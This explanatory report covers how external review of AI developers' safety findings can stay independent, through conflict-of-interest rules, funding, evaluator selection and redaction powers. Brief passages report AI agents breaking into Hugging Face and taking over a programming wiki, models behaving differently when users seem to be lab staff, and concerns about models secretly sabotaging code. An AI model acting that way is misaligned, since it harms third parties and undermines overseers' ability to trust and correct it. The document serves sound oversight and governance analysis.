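# Keeping external review of AI safety findings independent of the company reviewed: conflict rules, advisory or binding force, and disclosure of the review process

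## What external review is for, and how a developer can capture it

In an external review of AI safety findings, people outside the company that built an AI system (the *developer*) assess the developer's findings about that system. A *safety finding* is a claim, with its evidence, about how dangerous an AI system is or how well its safeguards work. For example, a developer might find that a model gives a novice no real help towards building a biological weapon, or that the company's monitoring would catch a model secretly sabotaging its code. Developers use these findings to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to give it. They publish some of them in *risk reports*, which give the developer's estimates of the dangers its models pose and the evidence for each estimate.

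A developer that writes its own risk report has a conflict of interest, because it also has a product to sell. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, conceded part of this in a September 2026 essay. He wrote that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out that line as the telling one. Outsiders can rarely tell from public documents whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Developers do leave things out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI. Researchers later found that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier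 episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

Publishing everything would not fix this. Some of the detail would help attackers, some is a legitimate trade secret, and much of it means little to non-experts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want something closer to financial auditing, in which an independent expert sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. This works only if the expert really is independent.

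### Four forms of review

The most familiar form of external review is testing a model. The reviewer gets to use it, sometimes before release, and measures what it can do or tries to push it past its safeguards (red-teaming). The results are evidence about one model under test conditions, and those conditions affect how models behave. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks fixed and varied the user's apparent identity. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to users presented as AI lab employees. So a developer that tests its own model may see slightly better behaviour than its customers will.

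Another reviewer might start from the developer's written risk report and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its staff read a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

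Checking compliance is narrower work. An auditor compares a company's practice with the law or with the company's own *safety framework*, a policy many developers publish on which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Some policy proposals would give this work to *independent verification organisations*, private bodies licensed or recognised by government. The risk is that whoever writes the requirements makes them cover too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change much about how employers behaved. The paper warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

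Embedded assessment puts the reviewer inside the company for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. This lets evaluators do things that a tester who receives a finished model cannot. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to staff.

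These forms differ most in how much the reviewer has to rely on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on this basis, using four assurance levels. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. An ordinary review today can detect a developer's mistakes much more easily than deliberate deception.

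### From Google's council to evaluators with badges

In an early attempt at outside scrutiny, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019, made up of eight outsiders who were to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The dispute was about one member, but it also showed how dependent the council was on Google, which had picked the members, set their task, and could dissolve the council at will. Later external reviews were more technical and more modest. As developers began to write long risk reports, outsiders began to review them, and in October 2025 METR published one of the first such reviews, of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk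 of sabotage by its models.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The heads of rival companies responded within hours. Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and the details needed work, but neither commits to admitting evaluators in the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Later that month, several developers signed a voluntary White House accord that includes external audits and oversight by company boards, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,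 Safety Promises* reported. By mid-October, a METR team had started work inside Anthropic. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Until a legislature does that, a company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

### Five levers of capture

*Vendor capture* occurs when the reviewer's work serves the interest of the developer (the "vendor"). A developer can cause it in five ways, most of which it can use without noticing.

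A developer can most obviously capture a reviewer through payment, because a reviewer that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to keep it happy. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture said that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system for funding such work exists. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI systems, states in its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and should accept no payment that depends on what it finds.

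Even an unpaid reviewer may owe the job to the developer, because the developer usually chooses the reviewer. Anthropic selected all of its current evaluators, which are METR, Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The risk is "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient assessor. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's plan for AI legislation proposes to address this with a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

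A developer can also capture a review by controlling access. A reviewer who relies on a company laptop and badge can work only as long as both keep functioning. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion. That seems right as a description of the arrangement, since a unilateral commitment binds nobody but the company that made it. But Anthropic made its promise very publicly, so expelling the evaluators would be news. It would draw far less attention by answering requests slowly or declining to renew the arrangement when its term runs out.

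A developer can also influence a review at the end of the process, by controlling what is published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before publication. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be the whole explanation, but readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

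Finally, job moves between developers and reviewers can create conflicts of interest. A reviewer who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason not to write a harsh report this year, and one who used to work there may be judging friends or their own past work. Such moves are normal in so small a field. For example, Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, which went on to evaluate OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that this softened METR's conclusions, and a rule excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would exclude much of the available expertise. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend a *cooling-off period*, a fixed time that must pass before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

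### Why capture needs no bad faith

Most of the items on that list don't require corrupting anyone. Suppose five honest reviewers, using different but defensible methods, would put the chance of serious harm from a model at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percent. The developer talks to all five and hires the one whose approach it finds most sensible, who happens to be the one at 2 percent. Nobody has lied or taken a bribe, but the public reads 2 percent when the average of the five estimates is 5. If this is repeated over a few years, the lenient reviewers will have contracts, staff and a track record, while the severe ones will have moved on to other work.

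Friendship with a company's staff can also make reviewers less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges quotes a disclosure by METR that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff.

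This is hard because the closeness is also useful. Chiodo also told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, because auditors need access to people above all. A reviewer who stays away from the developer's staff will miss what the staff know. So it makes more sense to ask which ties still allow an independent review, and who outside the company is told about them, than to look for a reviewer with no ties at all.

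### Three powers called a veto

Disputes about external review keep running into the word "veto", which people use for three separate powers.

A reviewer has a *release veto* if its negative conclusion stops the developer from releasing a model. A review with that force is *binding*. In an *advisory* review, the developer must hear the conclusions but may reject them. In June 2026 Amodei argued that government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The embedded evaluators in his September essay do not have that power. Their tasks are to verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models.

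A *developer's publication veto* lets the company under review stop the reviewer's report from coming out. Anthropic has renounced this power over METR, according to a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic says that it "cannot veto publication" but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. The more a company redacts, the closer redaction comes to a veto, and the main safeguard in practice is the reviewer's freedom to announce how much is missing.

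A *review board's publication veto* lets a committee block someone else's safety finding, usually on the ground that it would help people do harm. That worry is reasonable because a precise account of how a safeguard fails can also serve as instructions for defeating it. In biology, an American biosecurity board urged two journals in December 2011 to omit the methods from papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. The board could only advise, and a few months later it changed its mind about publication. With a veto, it could have blocked the papers by itself, rightly or wrongly.

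A person can consistently want reviewers to be able to block releases, want developers to be unable to block reports, and be undecided about boards that withhold dangerous details. Having one of these powers also doesn't confer another. A reviewer may be able to stop a launch without having the right to tell the public why, or may be free to publish everything but unable to stop the launch.

### Three families of safeguard

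Conflict-of-interest rules limit who may review. A *conflict of interest* is a tie that could bias a reviewer's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to bias it. The rules can bar a conflicted reviewer outright, impose a cooling-off period, or require *recusal*, which means the reviewer withdraws from the part of the work that the conflict affects. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, has clauses of this kind. Such rules address payment and the movement of staff, but they do less to stop a developer from choosing a lenient reviewer among candidates who have no conflicts.

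Rules on the force of a review determine what happens after a negative conclusion, and they mostly affect the reviewer's access. If a release has to wait for a finished review, a developer that denies the reviewer access also delays its own product. But the more a reviewer can block, the more a developer gains by capturing it. These rules can also limit a reviewer's power over publication, so that a board can advise against publishing a finding but cannot block it.

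Disclosure of the process, or *meta-transparency*, means publishing the conditions and limits of a review separately from its findings: who chose the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer saw, and what the developer removed. It most directly addresses the developer's control of publication and choice of reviewer, which are the easiest forms of influence to hide. Disclosure does not prevent a developer from using that influence, but readers would interpret a report that found no problems differently if they knew the developer had approached two other reviewers first.

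## Deciding who may review: rules on financial and personal ties

A conflict-of-interest rule must list the ties that count and say what happens to a reviewer who has one. Most of the debate in AI is about the list, but the consequence matters at least as much, because a shareholding that disqualifies a reviewer under one rule may only have to be disclosed in an appendix under another.

### From a ban to a footnote

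The strictest consequence of a tie is a ban on reviewing, whatever the person promises or discloses. American auditors face several such bans. For example, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules prohibit an accountant who audits a listed company, and the accountant's spouse, from owning any shares in it.

Banning reviewers who have financial ties works well when other qualified people can do the review. In 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* stopped taking editorials and review articles from anyone with a financial interest in the companies whose products they discussed. Its editors loosened the rule in 2002, explaining that in two years they had managed to commission and publish only one article on a novel treatment for their series on drug therapy. The new rule excluded only people with significant interests, defined as more than $10,000 a year from one company. Medicine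 has a very large supply of specialists, and far fewer people can judge whether an AI model could sabotage its developer's code without anyone noticing.

A cooling-off period is a temporary ban. Its drawback is that knowledge goes out of date, since someone who left a developer a year ago knows how it trained and monitored models that it has since replaced. The best-known example is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. An audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. A company that hires someone from its audit team into one of these posts may therefore have to find a new auditor. This deters such hiring because listed companies must have an audit. The same rule might not deter an AI developer whose external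 review is voluntary, because the developer might be happy to lose a tough evaluator.

Recusal keeps a person with a conflict on the team but out of the work the conflict affects. Panels that write American heart-disease guidelines use a mild version, in which a panellist with a relevant tie may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Recusal is practical only when the work can be divided. If six people spend two months reviewing one developer from the inside, a reviewer who recuses herself from everything about that developer has no work left to do on the project.

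Disclosing financial and personal ties is the easiest measure to adopt, and almost every AI evaluator relies on it. The reviewer continues the review, and readers decide how much to discount the result.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, chooses among such measures case by case when its own staff have ties to a grant applicant. It weighs how intense the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer exists. These criteria make the trade-off explicit, but the policy is weakest in the smallest fields, where alternative reviewers are hardest to find.

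According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise on the safety of the most advanced models sits inside the companies that build them, but talent is not what is lacking, since evaluators, security firms and the big audit firms already have much of what is needed. Both claims can be true, because the number of qualified people depends on the task. Thousands of people could check whether a developer followed its own security policy, so a ban on conflicted reviewers would still leave plenty to choose from. For the hardest questions about a model's hidden behaviour, there may be only a few dozen qualified people, many of them former employees of AI developers, and a ban could leave no good reviewers.

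### How far ties bias results, and what disclosure does about it

The best numbers come from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product 27 percent more often and drew favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. Their conclusions also matched their own results less well.

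Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). So the bias probably comes from choices that a checklist misses, such as a weak comparison drug or a convenient dose. AI evaluators routinely make similar choices, such as which tasks to set, how long to let the model try, and how much help to give it.

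This is good evidence for strict rules on who sponsors a study. It is much weaker evidence about personal ties, because the review compared sponsors and did not look at whether a researcher had worked for the company or had a spouse who did. Companies may also prefer to fund studies of products that look promising, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

The founding experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest had a discouraging result. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had students guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got advice from another student who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In half of the cases where advisers earned more for high guesses, the guesser knew about this incentive.

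Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers discounted the advice when they knew of the conflict, but not by enough. Their own guesses averaged about $14, $17 and $18 respectively, and were further off when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden. The experimenters offered two explanations, that advisers inflate their advice because they expect guessers to discount it, and that they feel entitled to exaggerate once guessers have been warned.

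The coin-jar experiment is only a partial guide to AI safety review. The students met once, had no reputation to protect, and could not get a second opinion, whereas rivals and journalists will scrutinize a published AI review. But ordinary readers of a risk assessment are in much the same position as the guessers, because they know that a conflict exists but not how much to correct for it.

One answer is to disclose ties to people who can act on the information, as *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) did. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they acknowledge in their disclosure that several recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The research institute RAND gave that disclosure to peer reviewers with no stake in the outcome, reasoning that research shows such warnings sharpen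 scrutiny. The evidence for that is mixed at best. In a randomised trial at an emergency medicine journal (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019), reviewers of nearly 1,500 manuscripts gave much the same ratings whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts of interest. RAND probably helped its reviewers more by giving them pointed questions, such as whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted parties.

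### The rules AI evaluators have now

AEF-1, which comes with a checklist, is the nearest thing to a common rulebook. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum that issued AEF-1. Under section 2.2, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and more specific prompts follow. AEF-1 therefore prohibits control by the developer but mostly leaves other ties to disclosure.

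The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026 goes further on organisations. Under the letter, which more than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators should "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, and frontier AI companies should not own or govern them. The letter also restricts other significant business between an evaluator and the developer. Accenture would struggle to meet this condition as an evaluator of Anthropic, because in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly bars auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The letter's stated minimum does not cover the ties of individual staff.

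METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its full policy also includes a test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff write down the full details of a conflict and how the conflicted person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all that would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Because the test does not depend on a list, it catches ties that the policy's drafters did not think of. However, METR has to judge how the outsider would react, and people tend to assume that outsiders would trust them.

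The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 proposal by the EU's AI Office to score evaluators, who would have to show both expertise and freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Experts from 19 organisations broadly liked the idea but pressed for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. A score suits ties that vary in degree, such as whether a client provides 5 percent of an evaluator's revenue or 50. It also lets strong expertise make up for weak independence, unless the AI Office sets a minimum for each. If the scores are too hard to earn, developers could avoid independent evaluation, because the EU's code of practice excuses those that search early and still find no qualified independent evaluator.

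American states have also started to write independence into law. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list a California law of September 2026 under which a body must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to earn official status, and an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Applying the Illinois law will require deciding which ties disqualify an auditor.

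### Shares, gifts, free computing and consulting

Share ownership is the easiest tie to write rules for. Anthropic's own criterion, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. The news publication Transformer has stricter rules than most evaluators. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bar staff from owning individual stocks in companies they cover, or AI-related funds, but allow broad index funds. That exception is sensible, because almost anyone with a pension now owns a small stake in several AI developers.

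Evaluators disagree about taking money from developers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Apollo Research charges a fair market price for its work and refuses side grants and investments from the companies it evaluates. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10 percent of its total, and *We are committed to transparency* extends that cap to charities that act for a developer. Transluce said on a fundraising page that about 20 percent of its funding was earned revenue, and that donations would let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives diverge. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small enough for one client's money to matter a great deal. One proposed remedy is pooled funding.

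Free access to AI models is easy to overlook as a financial tie because no money changes hands. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text, and they give METR what it calls "significant free tokens". METR uses them for evaluations and also for its own research and engineering. An evaluator has to run the model it is evaluating, but free use for anything else is a subsidy that the developer could withdraw. METR could fix most of this by publishing the value of the tokens and paying for those it uses outside evaluations.

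Reviewers who have consulted for a company may also end up judging their own work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor on the system card (the published safety summary) for its model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Persuasion and mental health are different subjects, Hewitt mentions the consulting on his website, and past fees don't give a reviewer a stake in the result. Still, disclosing the consulting in the report would have taken only one sentence.

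Hiding a payment does more harm than the payment itself. In late 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25 percent of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which the best earlier score was 2 percent. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to its problems and solutions. The economist Paul Romer describes the episode in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He quotes a mathematician at Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, who believed the score was legitimate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. The payment might have drawn little comment if everyone had known about it from the start.

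### Past jobs and future ones

Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, wrote the most detailed attack on AEF-1. He complains that its 19 pages ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, while medical journals cover the subject in about a page. His best point is about the word "simultaneously" in the checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator can truthfully answer no even if a team member left the developer last month or has a job offer from it.

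Conflict rules elsewhere cover past interests. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and the disclosure form that many medical journals share covers the previous 36. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 evaluated OpenAI among others and credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but according to Bak-Coleman the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. In METR's defence, Cunningham was one contributor among many and had never hidden the move. Former employees also know where to look for problems, and some leave because they are unhappy with what they saw. But readers can't weigh a past job that they have to find on somebody's personal website, and it would also help them to know whether a former employee still holds shares.

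The job offer is harder to defend. Bak-Coleman reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that METR still answered "No" to the question on simultaneous employment. His link leads to the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have published this itself, under the general duty to disclose. That is to its credit, and the "No" was literally correct. But while a past job can't be undone, a team can quickly deal with a pending one by taking the person off the work. The American accountants' code of ethics requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to tell the firm and stop working on that audit until the offer is no longer open.

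Evaluation organisations face a similar temptation, because they want the developer to invite them back. Bak-Coleman lists this among the things AEF-1 cannot address. He is right, and I doubt that any conflict rule could, because nobody can sell, disclose or wait out the hope of future access. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR's financial independence shifted its dependence to access. The remedy has to come from the terms of the agreement between the evaluator and the developer.

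### Spouses and friends

Older rules treat a spouse's money as the reviewer's own, which for most purposes it is. American researchers with federal health funding must count the holdings of their spouses and dependent children, according to one company's version of the rule, Anivive's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026). Shares in a listed company plus the past year's payments from it count once they total more than $5,000, while any equity in a private company counts. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives and colleagues, and mocks it with a story about an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, who still works at the company. AEF-1 does have a gap on siblings, and most of the older rules are also weaker on siblings.

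The case that drew public attention involved one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer if the appointment was not under discussion during the investigation, and nothing in Curi's report suggests that it was. But a rule that covers a reviewer's own job talks should also cover a spouse's, or the same question will keep coming up.

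Friendships are hard to cover with conflict rules. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from reviewing Anthropic if its staff had to meet an accountant's standard of independence, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Transformer, by contrast, does not disclose friendships, though it bars a reporter from covering a company that employs the reporter's spouse. That approach seems more practical for a small field. For closeness that develops during the work, Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over the client after five years, which is a blunter remedy than disclosure. Because AI moves quickly, an embedded review team could reasonably rotate much sooner.

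### Rival developers and the donors behind the donors

Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator but does not mention the developer's rivals. Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator of OpenAI, or OpenAI an evaluator of Anthropic. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, but would not stop the evaluation. The heart guideline panels treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as a tie to the product under review.

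His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A minority investor in a start-up often has little. The worry is also unusual, because a reviewer funded by a rival has a reason to be too harsh, and OpenAI presumably knew about the investment when it chose Goodfire. The wording of the September letter happens to cover rivals, since it rules out ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general.

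Donors are the last item on his list, and may be the hardest problem for evaluators to fix. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on gifts from people who own shares in them. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, took part. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money. METR bars gifts from employees of frontier companies, but not from investors in those companies.

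A donor with a stake in Anthropic would gain if METR went easy on it, but Tallinn has also spent years warning about the dangers of AI, so it is far from clear whether any pressure from him would favor the company. METR has many donors and could survive losing one. It has also moved away from the field's dominant funder, Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. Spreading the funding like this protects independence better than banning investors would, since a ban would exclude a good share of the people who care enough about AI safety to fund it. It would still be easy to publish a list of which large donors hold stakes in which developers.

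### Shared beliefs and political loyalties

Much of the public criticism of evaluators concerns their beliefs. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and its donors have put a lot of money into work on the risk of AI catastrophe. AI companies and safety officials reply to the criticism that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

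Bak-Coleman makes the charge about structure. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He names Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and at a funder linked to effective altruism before co-founding Guidelight, one of the Forum's twelve members. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity had set up the inspectors. The question is fair, but the analogy is only half right, because people would expect an oil-funded inspector to play down the danger, while effective altruists are usually accused of exaggerating the dangers of AI.

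The subtler risk is that a reviewer who shares one developer's beliefs will trust it more than the others. Many Anthropic staff have roots in the same movement. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere about safety may well be right, but may still check their claims less carefully.

Recusal cannot deal with this, since reviewers cannot step aside from their own worldview, and a test of belief would be worse than the problem. Using several reviewers with different outlooks helps more. The September letter calls for more than one evaluation organisation in each company, free to report how their conclusions differ. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which risks need checking and evaluators only check them. That would remove from evaluators the choice that ideology can influence most. They also want evaluation to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. Some of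 them work for an evaluation company that could benefit from this wider remit, so their proposal deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

Reviewers' political loyalty becomes an issue if the government takes over the reviews. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that companies in heavily regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulators want, and that an evaluator inside the executive branch will not look for models that are loyal to that branch. It wants Congress to set up an independent technical team with legal authority to test models. A team that answers to Congress would still be overseen by politicians, but they would come from both parties.

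### One reviewer under three rules

A hypothetical reviewer left a privately held developer eight months ago. Her husband owns shares in the company, and she has not yet answered its offer to return. Her team is about to review the developer's newest model.

| Tie | AEF-1 | METR's "reasonable person" test | US rules for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eight months ago | Not simultaneous employment; disclose as a potential conflict | Depends on what she worked on | May not audit any period in which she worked there |
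| Husband's shares | Disclose as a potential conflict | Very likely fails | Barred until he sells |
| Pending job offer | Not simultaneous employment; disclose as a potential conflict | Very likely fails | Off the audit until she declines |

Under AEF-1, she can stay on the team as long as the evaluator discloses all three ties, and the truthful answer to the question about simultaneous employment is "no". Under METR's test, she would probably be removed or limited to a minor task. Any outsider who read those three facts together would trust the review less, though METR's own staff would have to reach that conclusion. The audit rules allow no discretion over the shares or the offer.

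The rules are less strict about her old job. The auditors' rule depends on which period the work covers, so the eight months since she left don't settle the question. If the developer began training the model while she was there, she would be reviewing decisions that she or her friends had made, and she should stay off the review even after two years. If training began after she left, the rule would let her take part. Her husband may not be able to sell his shares, since private companies often restrict sales. In that case, turning down the offer would not be enough to get her back on the team.

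## Paying and appointing reviewers without giving the developer leverage

A review team can satisfy every rule on financial and personal ties and still depend on the developer because of how the review is arranged. If the developer hired the team's organisation, pays its fee and decides whether to invite it back, everyone on the team could lose next year's work over a harsh report.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The pollution regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plants still hired and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response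 of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed the system produced unreliable information.

### How shopping for a lenient reviewer works

When companies shop for a lenient reviewer, a reputation for leniency brings in work. Price competition makes this worse, because a client that only wants a pass has no reason to pay for careful measurement. In Gujarat, a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking readings at all.

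Official approval of the reviewers doesn't stop this. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that missed the top rating at one agency would go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. That is a bad sign for AI, where a reviewer may have only three or four possible clients, all large.

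### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues persuaded Gujarat's regulator to let them change the terms on which auditors worked. The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system and left the rest as they were.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned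 35,000.

Re-checks at plants under the old system found that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The re-checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit for suspended particles in the air, but the auditors had reported 7 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

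Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, though some false reporting continued. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

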